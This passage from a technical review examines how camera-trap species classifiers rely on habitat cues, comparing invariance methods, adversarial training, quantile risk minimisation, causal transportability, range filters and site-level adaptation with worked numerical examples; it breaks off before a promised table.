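So far, the drawback of caution has been the loss of cues that vary between sites. Domain-invariant training can also remove useful features that are the same everywhere, a problem that Wang, Zhou and colleagues call over-invariance. Suppose an ocelot's coat and tail both identify it at every site, and the coat alone is enough at the training cameras. A model that discards the tail is just as accurate in training, but it can't identify an ocelot at a new camera when only the tail is visible.

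The formal definition compares a full set of stable features, Z, with a smaller set O taken from it. O is over-invariant if

E[Y | O] = E[Y | Z] in the training data, but E[Y | O] ≠ E[Y | Z] in the test data,

where Y is the label. Wang, Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why this happens. A few training sites can't show which features will be needed elsewhere, and a strong penalty on differences between sites pushes the model towards using fewer features.

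They looked for the problem in artificial data with eight stable and eight unstable features. To test how strongly a trained network responded to a group of features, they set all the others to zero and measured the size of the network's internal output. Networks trained with IRM and VREx responded much less to some stable features than to others. This is weak evidence of harm, because each stable feature predicts the label almost perfectly on its own, so a network could ignore most of them without making more errors.

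The results for digits without colour are more convincing. Colour cannot help or mislead a classifier there, yet IRM scored four points below standard training, which suggests that it had learned less about the shapes. Over-invariance may also partly explain why IRM lost seven points at the training cameras in iWildCam.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy, DivIL, which adds a second task to domain-invariant training. The network must learn similar representations for two altered copies of the same example and different representations for different examples, which encourages it to keep more detail. With IRM, this raised accuracy from 65.3% to 66.4% on reversed digits and from 66.7% to 67.0% on digits without colour, but both gains are smaller than the variation between runs. On each of eight graph datasets, six of them from drug discovery, DivIL improved on the invariance method it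 started from, by 0.4 to 4.9 points.

It isn't clear that these gains come from correcting over-invariance. In a test on pairs of sentences, the added task improved on standard training even without any invariance penalty, so it may simply be a good way to train a network.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect invariance to discard information. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, consider a strict form in which the label and the network's description of a picture must have the same joint distribution at every training site. The description can then carry no more information about the label at any site than pictures from the least informative site carry. Suppose each picture from two clear cameras carries 3 bits of information about the species, and each picture from a foggy third camera carries 1 bit. The description can carry at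 most 1 bit at any camera, so it loses at least 2 bits at each clear camera.

If one classifier could do best at all three cameras, the strict requirement would therefore raise the lowest achievable total loss across the cameras by at least 4 bits. Real methods only approximate this requirement, which no classifier could meet exactly for cameras that record different mixtures of species.

A second theorem in the paper shows that discarding information relevant at a new site raises the lowest achievable loss there. But reaching that loss requires knowing how the information relates to the label at the new site. If the animals swapped habitats, habitat would still carry information about the species, but a classifier trained before the swap would use it wrongly.

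*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) reports a related pattern in trained networks. In some cases, greater invariance came with worse representations of unseen domains, which limited accuracy on those domains.

### Training against pixel attacks

A pixel attack changes a picture slightly, often too little for a person to notice, in whatever way most increases the classifier's error. The usual defence is to train the classifier on pictures altered in this way. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that this training can make the classifier rely more on the background.

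They begin with a linear model that predicts a number Y from features X with weights θ. Some features are core and some are spurious. The spurious ones are correlated with the core ones but add nothing once the core ones are known. Standard training with unlimited data therefore gives them no weight. An attacker can now add a change δ to the features, as long as its size is at most ε. The model has to minimise

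E[max over δ of (Y − (X + δ)·θ)²].

The attacker can move any prediction by at most ε‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is a measure of the size of the weights, and will move it in the direction that increases the error. If σ² is the mean squared error without an attack and the data are normally distributed, the loss becomes

σ² + 2cσε‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖², with c = √(2/π), or about 0.80.

The model can therefore benefit from keeping ‖θ‖ small, even if σ rises a little. Which norm to use depends on what limits the attacker. Suppose a spotted coat (core) and a forked tree (spurious) always occur together in training and have equally large values. The model can put a weight of 1 on the coat or ½ on each.

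| Limit on the attack | Measure of ‖θ‖ | Coat only | Coat and tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes (ℓ₁) | Largest weight | 1 | 0.50 |
| Square root of the sum of squared changes (ℓ₂) | Square root of the sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.71 |
| Largest change to any one feature (ℓ∞) | Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |

Under the first two limits, using the tree makes the model harder to attack, because an attacker who has to divide a fixed total amount of change between coat and tree can change each of them less. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so spreading the weight brings no benefit.

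If the tree's values are three times as large, however, a weight of ⅓ on the tree is enough to make the same prediction, which reduces ‖θ‖ from 1 to ⅓ even under the ℓ∞ limit. A change of the permitted size can then disguise the coat but is too small to disguise the tree.

Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features. The share of weight on the spurious features grew with the attack budget under the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ limits, but under the ℓ∞ limit it grew only when the researchers scaled those features up. When they disturbed the correlations between core and spurious features, performance dropped more for a model trained on all the features than for one trained on the core features alone.

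They also tested 20 image classifiers that other researchers had trained against attacks on ImageNet, ten with the ℓ₂ limit and ten with the ℓ∞ limit. One test moved objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or from random pictures. The difference in accuracy between these two kinds of background shows how much a classifier relies on the usual background. This difference was larger than with standard training for nine of the ten ℓ₂ classifiers and five of the ten ℓ∞ ones. For the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ₂ budget, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 18.9% relative to same-class backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ResNet-50 with standard training.

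On Waterbirds, the researchers kept each network fixed and trained only a new final layer. All ten ℓ₂ classifiers and six of the ten ℓ∞ ones had a larger accuracy gap between pictures with usual and unusual backgrounds than standard training produced.

Training against attacks also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 75.8% to 56.1% for the ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ₂ budget. A classifier that is worse at recognising objects might rely more on backgrounds for that reason alone. But the ℓ∞ classifiers lost about as much accuracy and relied on backgrounds less consistently, so the type of attack seems to matter too, as the linear analysis predicts.

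Two further tests help separate background changes from other kinds of shift. When noise or blur affected the whole picture, the attack-trained classifiers lost about the same proportion of their accuracy as standard ones. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places and positions, they lost a larger proportion than the standard ones did. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and rotation as well as the background, so it doesn't isolate reliance on backgrounds.

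The theory treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, which suits an animal and its background better than it suits lighting that falls on both. It also doesn't explain why some ℓ∞ training appeared to make wider networks rely less on backgrounds than standard training did.

If the pattern carries over to camera traps, training against ℓ₂ pixel attacks would make a classifier rely more on both the savanna and the forked tree. A swap of animals would then lower its accuracy more than before, so a team worried about such a swap would need a defence that deals with habitat directly.

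## Setting how much unlikely sites should count

How much a classifier relies on habitat depends partly on how much weight its training objective gives to sites where habitat would mislead it. A rare swap of animals hardly matters if the objective is the average risk over all sites, but it can matter more than everything else if the objective is the risk at the worst site. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) proposes an objective between the two, which disregards the worst sites, up to a chosen fraction of all sites.

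### What each objective assumes about new sites

Let R_d(θ) be the risk at site d of a model with parameters θ, and let D be the number of training sites.

| Objective | What training minimises | Assumption about new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | (1/D) × [R₁(θ) + … + R_D(θ)] | Each kind of site is as common as in the training data |
| Worst-case risk (GroupDRO) | The largest of R₁(θ), …, R_D(θ) | New sites are like the training sites, in any proportions |
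| Invariance penalty (IRM) | Average risk + λ × (penalty if the best predictor differs between sites) | Relationships shared by all the training sites hold everywhere |
| Quantile risk | The smallest t such that R_d(θ) ≤ t at a fraction α of sites | New sites come from the same population, and the worst 1 − α of them matter less |

Standard training is close to the first row, but it averages over pictures, so a camera with 8,000 pictures counts more than one with 200.

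GroupDRO stands for group distributionally robust optimisation. Another way to write its objective is

max over λ of [λ₁R₁(θ) + … + λ_D R_D(θ)],

where the λs are weights that can't be negative and add up to 1. The sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst site. GroupDRO therefore protects against any change in how common each kind of training site is, but not against a kind of site missing from the training data. On the coloured digits with the colours reversed, Eastwood and colleagues found that GroupDRO was right 29.0% of the time. Standard training was right 27.9% of the time.

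IRM reached 69.7% on the same test. The link between colour and label differed slightly between the two training domains, and the penalty pushes the classifier to ignore links that differ in this way. IRM can therefore protect against a reversal that never occurred in training. But the designer has to choose λ, the strength of the penalty, and its value doesn't translate directly into an assumption about new sites.

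The quantile objective has a setting that is easier to interpret. Formally, training chooses θ and t to make t as small as possible, subject to

P(R_d(θ) ≤ t) ≥ α,

where P is the probability over randomly drawn sites. Setting α to 0.5 minimises the median risk, and setting it to 1 minimises the worst-case risk. If the training sites are a random sample of the sites where people will use the model, α is roughly the probability that a new site's risk will be no higher than t. Eastwood and colleagues suggest collecting data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals and then deploying the model in all US hospitals. They admit that such independence is rare in practice, since hospitals share funders and suppliers, much as cameras in one project share equipment.

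### Estimating the quantile during training

Empirical Quantile Risk Minimisation (EQRM) is the algorithm that Eastwood and colleagues use to minimise this objective. It repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the average loss at each site in the current batch of training data.
2. Fit a smooth distribution to these site risks.
3. Find the α-quantile of the fitted distribution.
4. Change the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this quantile.

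In the simplest version, the fitted distribution is normal and the estimated quantile is

(mean of the site risks) + z × (standard deviation of the site risks),

where z is 0 for α = 0.50, 1.28 for α = 0.90 and 2.33 for α = 0.99. Suppose five cameras have risks of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.5. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation 0.77, so the estimate is 2.19 for α = 0.90 and 2.99 for α = 0.99. The second figure is higher than any of the five risks. The smoothing thus allows for new sites worse than any in the training data, which GroupDRO does not.

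For the camera-trap experiments, Eastwood and colleagues used kernel density estimation, which places a bell curve around each site's risk and averages the curves. Because each batch contained pictures from eight cameras, their formula gives each curve a standard deviation about 0.7 times that of the risks. This is a lot of smoothing, so an α of 0.90 sets a degree of caution more than an exact proportion of sites.

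As α approaches 1, differences between the sites dominate the estimate, and training pushes the model towards having the same risk at every site. On the coloured digits, this made EQRM ignore colour and raised its accuracy to 71.4%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on grey digits. But the researchers tried values of α from 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, equivalent to adding between 14 and 45 standard deviations to the mean, and used data from the test domain to choose among them. An α of 0.99 wouldn't have given the same protection, and a designer couldn't have learned from the training data that α needed to be so much higher.

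Pushing for equal risk can also do harm. Suppose half the cameras are clear and half are foggy. One model has a risk of 0.2 at the clear cameras and 1.0 at the foggy ones, and another has a risk of 1.0 at all of them. The first model is better, but its estimated quantile is 0.6 + 0.4z, which exceeds 1.0 once α is above 0.84. The normal version of EQRM would then rank the second model higher, and training with it would push up the loss at the clear cameras.

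### How common swaps must be before ignoring habitat pays

The linear model can show how often habitat would have to mislead a classifier before the classifier did better by ignoring it. The following calculation uses Gao and colleagues' settings of τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, with a habitat coefficient of length 1, but the calculation itself isn't theirs. It leaves out label noise and scene details and assumes the model already handles the foreground correctly.

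Let w be the fraction of its true coefficient that the model gives to habitat. At an ordinary site, the risk is

(1 − w)² + 0.1w².

At a swapped site, the animal appears in front of a landscape unrelated to its home. The model lacks all the information the home habitat would have provided, which contributes 1 to the risk, and also responds to the irrelevant landscape, which adds 1.1w². If the landscape is instead the exact opposite of the animal's home, the risk is (1 + w)² + 0.1w².

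| Model | Ordinary site | Unrelated landscape | Opposite landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses habitat (w = 0.91) | 0.091 | 1.909 | 3.727 |
| Ignores habitat (w = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a fraction q of sites have unrelated landscapes, the average risk of the model that uses habitat is 0.091(1 − q) + 1.909q. Ignoring habitat gives a risk of 1, so it has lower risk only if more than half of all sites have unrelated landscapes. With opposite landscapes, the threshold is a quarter. These thresholds don't depend on how noisy the pictures are, as long as the model uses the best weight for ordinary sites. With that weight, the gain from using habitat at an ordinary site always equals the harm from an unrelated landscape and is a third of the harm from an opposite one.

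Real swaps occur at rates far below either threshold. Even the share of species occurrences that Chen and colleagues found outside the mapped ranges was only 4%.

The comparison is also too generous to ignoring habitat, because a designer can reduce the weight without removing it. With unrelated landscapes at a fraction q of sites, the average risk is

1 − 2(1 − q)w + 1.1w²,

which is lowest when w is (1 − q) times its usual value of 0.91. If a tenth of sites are swapped, the best weight is 0.82 and the average risk is 0.264, compared with 0.273 for the usual weight. If half are swapped, the best weight is 0.45 and the risk is 0.773, while using habitat fully and ignoring it both give 1. So in this model some reliance on habitat is better than none unless every site is swapped. With opposite landscapes, the best weight reaches zero when half the sites are swapped.

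Standard training would produce the reduced weight if swapped sites made up the same share of a large training set as they do of new sites. The designer needs to intervene only if the two shares differ.

### What worst-case and quantile training would do

At any positive weight, a swapped site has a higher risk than an ordinary one, so the worst-case risk over all possible sites is 1 + 1.1w². This is lowest when w is zero, and worst-case training would therefore ignore habitat whether swaps affected half of all sites or one in a million. It would reduce the risk at swapped sites from 1.909 to 1 and raise the risk at ordinary sites from 0.091 to 1.

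GroupDRO minimises the worst case only over the sites in its training data. If one site in 1,000 is swapped, there is a 78% chance that none of the 243 training cameras is at a swapped site. GroupDRO would then not discourage the classifier from relying on habitat.

If all ordinary sites have one risk and all swapped sites have another, the quantile objective sets w to either 0.91 or zero. When α is at most 1 − q, the ordinary sites alone meet the requirement, so the swapped sites have no influence and w stays at 0.91. When α is above 1 − q, the requirement must cover some swapped sites, and w falls to zero. With 5% of sites swapped, a model with α = 0.94 would therefore give habitat its full weight of 0.91, and one with α = 0.96 would give it none. Neither would use the weight of 0.86 that minimises the average risk.

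In practice the change would be more gradual, because risks vary among ordinary sites and EQRM smooths them. With the normal version and a large training sample that includes the swapped sites, the best weight in this example is

[(1 − q) − z√(q(1 − q))] / 1.1,

or zero if this is negative. With 5% of sites swapped, it is 0.61 for α = 0.90 and 0.40 for α = 0.99. The algorithm is thus more cautious than the exact objective at 0.90 and less cautious at 0.99, and α can't be read as the precise point at which rare sites start to count.

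The superquantile, an alternative that Eastwood and colleagues describe in an appendix, avoids the sudden switch. It is the average risk over the worst 1 − α of sites, and is known in finance as conditional value at risk. If 5% of sites are swapped and α is 0.90, swapped sites make up half of the worst tenth, and the best weight is 0.45. Minimising the superquantile is equivalent to guarding against the worst reweighting of sites in which no site becomes more than 1/(1 − α) times as common as it is now. A designer who thinks swaps might be ten times as common as in the data could therefore set α to 0.90.

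### If mistakes at swapped sites cost more

An error at a swapped site can matter more than an ordinary one, as with the first rat on Santa Cruz Island. Suppose it counts twenty times as much. Using habitat fully then has an average loss of 0.091(1 − q) + 20 × 1.909q, and ignoring it has an average loss of (1 − q) + 20q. The two are equal when q is 1/21, or 4.8%. With opposite landscapes, the threshold is 1/61, or 1.6%. These thresholds are low enough for out-of-range animals to matter in some projects.

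An intermediate weight is again better than either extreme. If 4% of sites are swapped, the average loss is 1.61 when habitat is used fully, 1.76 when it is ignored, and 1.28 when its weight is 0.50. Minimising the exact quantile objective can't produce this weight. Multiplying the losses at swapped sites by twenty doesn't change how many sites are swapped, so the switch from full use to none stays at α = 1 − q. When the size of the loss matters, it is simpler to minimise the average loss with the factor of twenty included.

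In a real classifier, habitat matters less when the animal is clearly visible. This reduces both the gain from using habitat at ordinary sites and the harm at swapped ones, so the thresholds could be higher or lower. A team can estimate its own thresholds by measuring how much habitat helps at ordinary cameras and how much it hurts in pictures with the wrong background.

### Results at 48 new cameras

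Eastwood and colleagues calculated the risk at each of iWildCam's 48 test cameras. The table shows the mean, median, 90th percentile and maximum of these risks.

| Training method | Mean | Median | 0.90 quantile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| GroupDRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| DeepCORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
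| EQRM, α = 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

If the loss is the usual one for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, a risk of 5.25 means that the standard model typically gave the right label a probability of about 0.5% at its worst camera, so it was confidently wrong there.

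GroupDRO did worse than standard training on every measure in the table, including the maximum it is designed to reduce. The worst training cameras were evidently a poor guide to the worst test cameras. EQRM with α = 0.90 did better than standard training on every measure. This counts against the idea that any gain at the worst sites requires a loss on average. That trade-off applies only to a model that already makes the best use of its information. A model that relies on scene details doesn't, so a change in training can improve both the average and the worst sites.

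It is less clear that caution produced the improvement. EQRM isn't especially cautious at α = 0.50, yet its mean and maximum were already much lower than those of standard training. Every EQRM model started as a copy of the standard model and was trained further with a newly chosen learning rate, which could explain some of the difference. EQRM also averages the loss within each camera before comparing cameras, so cameras with many pictures don't dominate. Raising α from 0.50 to 0.90 lowered the mean from 1.11 to 0.98 but raised the maximum from 4.11 to 4.48. Only α = 0.99 improved on 0.50 in all four columns. Too little caution did do harm, as the mean at α = 0.25 was 2.03, the highest of any method.

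The lowest risk at any camera, which is not in the table, rose with α, from 0.004 at α = 0.50 to 0.12 at α = 0.99. One would expect this if EQRM gives up some performance at easy cameras to make the risks more equal.

The lower averages surprised Eastwood and colleagues, who suggested two explanations. The first is that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample. This is plausible, especially for the maximum, which depends on a single camera, and they give no error bars. The second is that the test sites in such benchmarks tend to be harder than the training sites. That seems less likely here, because Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to the two sets at random.

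Accuracy and macro F1 improved less than risk did, so much of the fall in risk may have come from lower confidence in wrong labels rather than from more correct labels. Accuracy at new cameras was 71.5% for standard training, 73.5% for α = 0.50 and 73.3% for α = 0.90. Macro F1 for the same three models was 30.6, 33.8 and 32.9, still below the 36.5 that Gao and colleagues obtained with same-species pasting. IRM's macro F1 was only 15.2, but Gao and colleagues reached 27.8 with it on the same benchmark, so the IRM model in this comparison was probably a poor example of the method.

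The second large dataset, in which each domain is a group of molecules, showed a slight trade-off. Mean risk rose from 0.051 with standard training to 0.053 with EQRM at α = 0.99, while maximum risk fell from 16.04 to 7.16. But the groups average only 3.6 molecules, so one badly misjudged molecule can determine the maximum.

On four of the camera locations that Beery and colleagues had used, EQRM averaged 47.8% accuracy at new cameras, standard training 46.1% and GroupDRO 43.2%. With settings chosen using data from the test camera, standard training was slightly ahead of EQRM, 53.0% to 52.2%. The method for choosing settings can therefore matter more than the choice among these objectives.

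None of these tests included swapped animals, so a low risk at the worst cameras doesn't imply protection against a misleading habitat.

### Naming what may change

A designer can also limit caution by stating which parts of the world may differ at new sites. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, do this with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The designer marks each variable whose mechanism (how its causes determine it) may differ at the new site. An algorithm then searches for the highest error a given classifier could have in any world that fits the diagram and the training data.

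The method starts with an arbitrary classifier, finds the world in which that classifier does worst, and generates data from that world. It then retrains the classifier to minimise its highest error over all the data generated so far, and repeats these steps until the worst case stops getting noticeably worse.

An example with a yes-or-no label shows why the markings matter. The training data come from two domains, and only some of the mechanisms may change.

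| What the classifier uses | Error in training domains | Error in one new domain |
|---|---|---|
| The label's causes and a feature whose mechanism may change | 1% and 4% | 49% |
| The label's causes alone | 20% and 20% | 20% |
| An effect of the label whose mechanism stays the same | 3% and 5% | 4% |

The first classifier has an error of about 90% in the worst case the diagram allows. The training method selected the third classifier, which has a worst-case error of about 5%. Using only causes would have been safe but needlessly inaccurate, much as Nastl and Hardt found with real tabular data.

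For camera traps, a designer could mark scene details and camera model as changeable and leave the link between habitat and species unmarked. The classifier could then still use habitat. If the designer marked that link too, the worst world would include the swap between Kenya and Guatemala, and the classifier could not rely on habitat. The diagram cannot show that a change is possible but rare, so the designer still has to decide which rare changes to rule out.

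On the coloured digits, Jalaldoust and colleagues allowed only the mechanism for colour to change. The worst-case error was about 95% for standard training, 90% for GroupDRO and 65% for IRM, all worse than guessing. Their method reached 25%, the lowest possible error, after three rounds. They caution that the comparison isn't fair, because their method received the diagram and the others couldn't use it. Drawing a diagram is also easier for digits, where colour is a separate variable, than for a photograph in which habitat and scene details share the same pixels.

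### Misjudging the size of a shift

A designer can set a limit on how much everything may change together, instead of naming what may change. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse what happens when that limit is wrong. They study operational decisions, such as how much stock to order, rather than image classifiers, but the same question arises for any robust method.

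In one approach that they study, training minimises the highest expected loss over all distributions within a distance r of the training data. The distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They prove an upper bound on the excess loss in the new environment, which contains two terms that depend on r:

L × (distance to the new environment that r fails to cover) + (penalty for guarding against everything within r).

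L measures how fast the loss can change as the data change. Raising r shrinks the first term until r covers the actual shift. Raising r further only increases the penalty.

The second approach, robust satisficing, sets an acceptable loss instead of a distance. It accepts a slightly higher loss on the training data so that the loss grows more slowly as conditions change. In one example, the quantity z equals 1 in training, the decision x lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is |1 − xz|. Standard training chooses x = 1, while satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 chooses x = 0.4. If z stays at 1, the loss is 0 for x = 1 and 0.6 for x = 0.4. If z rises to 3, the loss is 2 for x = 1 and 0.2 for x = 0.4.

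The better approach, judged by its bound on the loss, depends on what the designer knows. If the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, setting r to that size is better. If the designer knows the direction but has greatly underestimated the size, satisficing has the smaller bound. If the estimate is correct or too high, the theory doesn't establish which is better, because r then covers the whole shift but carries a larger penalty. Li and colleagues compare upper limits on the loss, so a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a better decision in a particular case.

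For habitat, the designer roughly knows the direction of the shift but not how common it is. In the linear example, suppose the designer chooses the best weight for an assumed fraction q̂ of swapped sites when the true fraction is q. The average risk is then higher than it needs to be by

0.91 × (q̂ − q)².

Assuming no swaps when a tenth of sites are swapped makes the result only 0.009 worse, but assuming that half are swapped when the true figure is 1% makes it 0.22 worse. Small mistakes in either direction hardly matter, so a rough estimate of q is enough.

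A rough estimate of the fraction of swapped sites works less well if errors there count twenty times as much. When the true fraction is 1%, assuming zero raises the loss 0.03 above the minimum, while assuming 5% raises it 0.13 above. Overestimating how common swapped sites are can therefore do more harm than ignoring them, even when errors there are much more serious.

Sometimes a designer has no basis for even a rough estimate. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, point out that a robust method may then have to guard against such a wide range of errors that its guarantee is useless. They propose comparing a decision's worst-case loss with the lowest achievable worst-case loss, and keeping the gap small for every possible size of error at once. In the habitat example, if the fraction of swapped sites could be anything from 0 to 1, a simple version of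 this method would give habitat half its usual weight, and the gap would never exceed 0.23. If the designer could rule out fractions above 10%, habitat would keep 95% of its usual weight and the gap would never exceed 0.003.

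## Using information about each site after deployment

In the linear example, the best weight for habitat depended on how common swapped sites are, which a designer can only estimate before deployment. Once a camera is in place, the team knows its location and receives pictures from it, so the team can adjust the classifier to that site.

| Information from the site | How a system can use it | Main drawback |
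|---|---|---|
| Location | Rule out species that don't live in the area | Out-of-range animals lose their species label |
| Unlabelled pictures | Estimate what the background means there | Needs strong assumptions about the classifier's mistakes |
| Empty frames | Paste stored animals onto them and retrain | Can't cover a species with no stored pictures |
| Labelled pictures | Train further on them | Takes experts' time and months of waiting |

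The habitat is the same in every picture from a single camera, so it is mainly useful for indicating which species to expect. Other information about the local species can also indicate this, and a team can check and correct that information more easily than a cue inside a network.

### Range filters

SpeciesNet takes the location as a separate, optional input. According to the documentation of Google's *SpeciesNet*, the user can enter a country and, for the United States, a state. The system then works as follows:

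1. A detector finds the animal, and the classifier gives its five most likely labels with scores.
2. If the top label is a species that the rules exclude from that country or state, the system replaces it with a broader group that occurs there, such as a family.
3. If no species has a high enough score, the system also moves up to a broader group.
4. It reports the final label together with the five original labels and scores.

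SpeciesNet uses location only in the second step, so location doesn't affect the classifier's scores. If the user doesn't enter a country, the filter is off, and SpeciesNet might label an animal in England as a kangaroo. A team that expects unusual species can switch the filter off without retraining, whereas a network that has learned to use habitat would have to be retrained to stop using it.

Suppose SpeciesNet correctly recognises an elephant in Guatemala. With the filter on, the final label would probably be "mammal", but "elephant" would still be in the list of original labels. The team could find such cases by searching for pictures whose top original label is a species that the filter excludes for that country. If a network instead relied on habitat and called the elephant a tapir, the team might see no sign of the error.

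The filter makes limited use of the location. Suppose a picture from England gets a score of 0.5 for white-tailed deer, an American species, and 0.4 for roe deer, which is native. SpeciesNet would label it "deer family". Multiplying each score by how common the species is in England would give "roe deer", which is almost certainly right. But a white-tailed deer that had escaped from a park would then get a wrong label instead of a vague one.

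A country is also a coarse unit, so the filter can't use the difference between forest and savanna within Kenya. On Santa Cruz Island, this coarseness is an advantage. Rats live elsewhere in California, so the filter should keep the label "rat", which a list of species known on the island would exclude.

Vague labels can be common. Fergus ran SpeciesNet, with its filter set to the United Kingdom, on 20,212 pictures from a British citizen-science project. It named the exact species, or correctly reported an empty frame, in 59.0% of them. Counting many of the correct but broader labels raised this to 73.4%. SpeciesNet answered "rabbit and hare family" 2,609 times, though low confidence may explain more of these answers than the filter does. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports better results on a set of projects left out of training, where SpeciesNet named a species 83%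 of the time and was right in 94.5% of those cases.

Filters can also use probabilities instead of a fixed list. BirdNET, which identifies birds by sound, has a range model that estimates how likely each species is to be present each week of the year. Its developers recommend that researchers who know their study area use their own species list instead. According to BirdNET's *Creating Your Own Species List*, the estimates may be wrong in regions with few bird records. iNaturalist has suggested using its own range model to flag unusual sightings, which may be mistakes or the first sign of an invasive species. A range model used this way would flag the first rat on an island rather than filter it out.

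### Learning what a cue means from unlabelled pictures

Location can't reveal that a familiar cue has changed its meaning. Stable Feature Boosting, a method from *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), tries to discover this from unlabelled pictures. It divides the information in a picture into stable features, whose relationship with the label is the same at every site, and unstable ones, whose relationship varies. It then has four steps:

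1. Apply a classifier that uses only stable features to the new pictures, which gives each a provisional label.
2. Train a second classifier to predict these provisional labels from the unstable features alone.
3. Correct the second classifier for the errors in the provisional labels.
4. Combine the two classifiers.

The second step leaves out the stable features because a classifier that had them could simply reproduce the provisional labels.

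For habitat, the new pictures have to come from several cameras, since one camera shows only one habitat. Suppose a team puts cameras in both forest and savanna and treats them as a single new site. Half the pictures show elephants and half show tapirs. A classifier that looks only at the animal is right 75% of the time on each species. In the training data elephants lived in savanna, but the team doesn't know that here 90% of elephants are in forest and 90% of tapirs are in savanna.

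Out of 1,000 pictures, 500 are from forest, and these show 450 elephants and 50 tapirs. On average, the classifier calls 350 of them elephants and 150 tapirs. An animal that it calls an elephant has a 75% chance of being one, and an animal that it calls a tapir has a 25% chance of being an elephant. The average probability of an elephant in the forest pictures is therefore

(350 × 0.75 + 150 × 0.25) / 500 = 0.60.

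This is too low because the classifier's mistakes pull the average towards one half. The correction is

P(elephant | forest) = (0.60 + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

where ε₁ is the average probability of "elephant" that the classifier gives to real elephants, and ε₀ is the equivalent for tapirs. Both are 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.625, and the team can estimate them without labels if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. The result is 0.225 / 0.25, or 0.90, which is correct.

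The method combines the two classifiers by multiplying their odds and dividing by the overall odds of an elephant, which are 1 here. If a forest animal looks like an elephant, the combined odds are 3 × 9, or 27 to 1. If it looks like a tapir, they are ⅓ × 9, or 3 to 1, so the method still classifies it as an elephant. The combined classifier is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the classifier that ignores habitat. A classifier that still treated savanna as strong evidence of an elephant would be right only about 10% of the time.

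The first artificial dataset in the table below has the same proportions as this example. The other rows show a second artificial dataset, the digits with reversed colours, and sketches of objects classified by a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons. All figures are percentages.

| Test data | Standard training | IRM | Stable features only | Stable Feature Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
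| Artificial, assumption holds | 9.9 | 74.9 | 74.7 | 89.2 |
| Artificial, assumption fails | 11.6 | 69.6 | 74.9 | 88.6 |
| Reversed colours | 27.9 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 88.1 |
| Sketches | 65.4 | 65.6 | 69.7 | 71.8 |

On the digits, the method came close to the 89.9% accuracy of a network trained on labelled pictures with reversed colours. The gains on ordinary images were much smaller. Adapting to sketches, photographs, paintings or cartoons added 2.1 to 2.9 points, and on the Camelyon17 tumour slides all the methods did about equally well after careful tuning. The method helps most when an unstable cue is very informative, as colour was designed to be in the digits.

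### When the correction goes wrong

The correction assumes that the stable features X_S and the unstable features X_U are independent once the label Y and the site E are known:

X_S ⊥ X_U | (Y, E).

In the example, this means that the classifier is equally likely to mistake an elephant for a tapir in forest and in savanna. This may be false, because real forests hide parts of animals. Suppose the classifier recognises 65% of elephants and 85% of tapirs in forest, but 85% of elephants and 65% of tapirs in savanna. Its overall accuracy is 75% for each species. If the animals in each habitat are half elephants and half tapirs, the method would wrongly estimate that 70% of savanna animals are elephants. It would give a savanna animal that the classifier labels a tapir a 44% chance of being an elephant, when the true chance is 19%.

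The method still worked on the second artificial dataset, where the assumption is false. The paper suggests that the test data violated the assumption only slightly, or that a weaker assumption is enough.

Stability is also hard to achieve because the probability of each species given the animal's appearance has to be the same at every site, and that probability depends on how common each species is there. If only a tenth of the pictures in the example showed elephants, the label "elephant" would be right 25% of the time instead of 75%, even though the animals looked the same. The mix of species varies so much between cameras that a team would have to correct for it first.

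The team also needs enough pictures. The estimate of 0.90 in the example has a standard error of about 0.04 with 500 unlabelled forest pictures and about 0.13 with 50. In this example, it takes roughly nine unlabelled pictures to match the precision given by one labelled picture.

### Fine-tuning on a camera's own pictures

Labelled pictures avoid these assumptions, but they don't guarantee an improvement. Jeon and colleagues tested this with StreamTrap, their collection of pictures from 546 cameras. They divided each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days, or longer if there were few pictures. After each period, they trained BioCLIP 2 further on all the labelled pictures from that camera so far and tested it on the next period. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each species.

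BioCLIP 2's accuracy without any such training ranged from over 90% at some cameras to under 80% at others, so Jeon and colleagues closely studied twenty cameras with a wide range of initial scores. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy at all twenty, while an improved version raised it at fifteen. The table gives averages for the ten cameras where BioCLIP 2 initially did best and the ten where it did worst.

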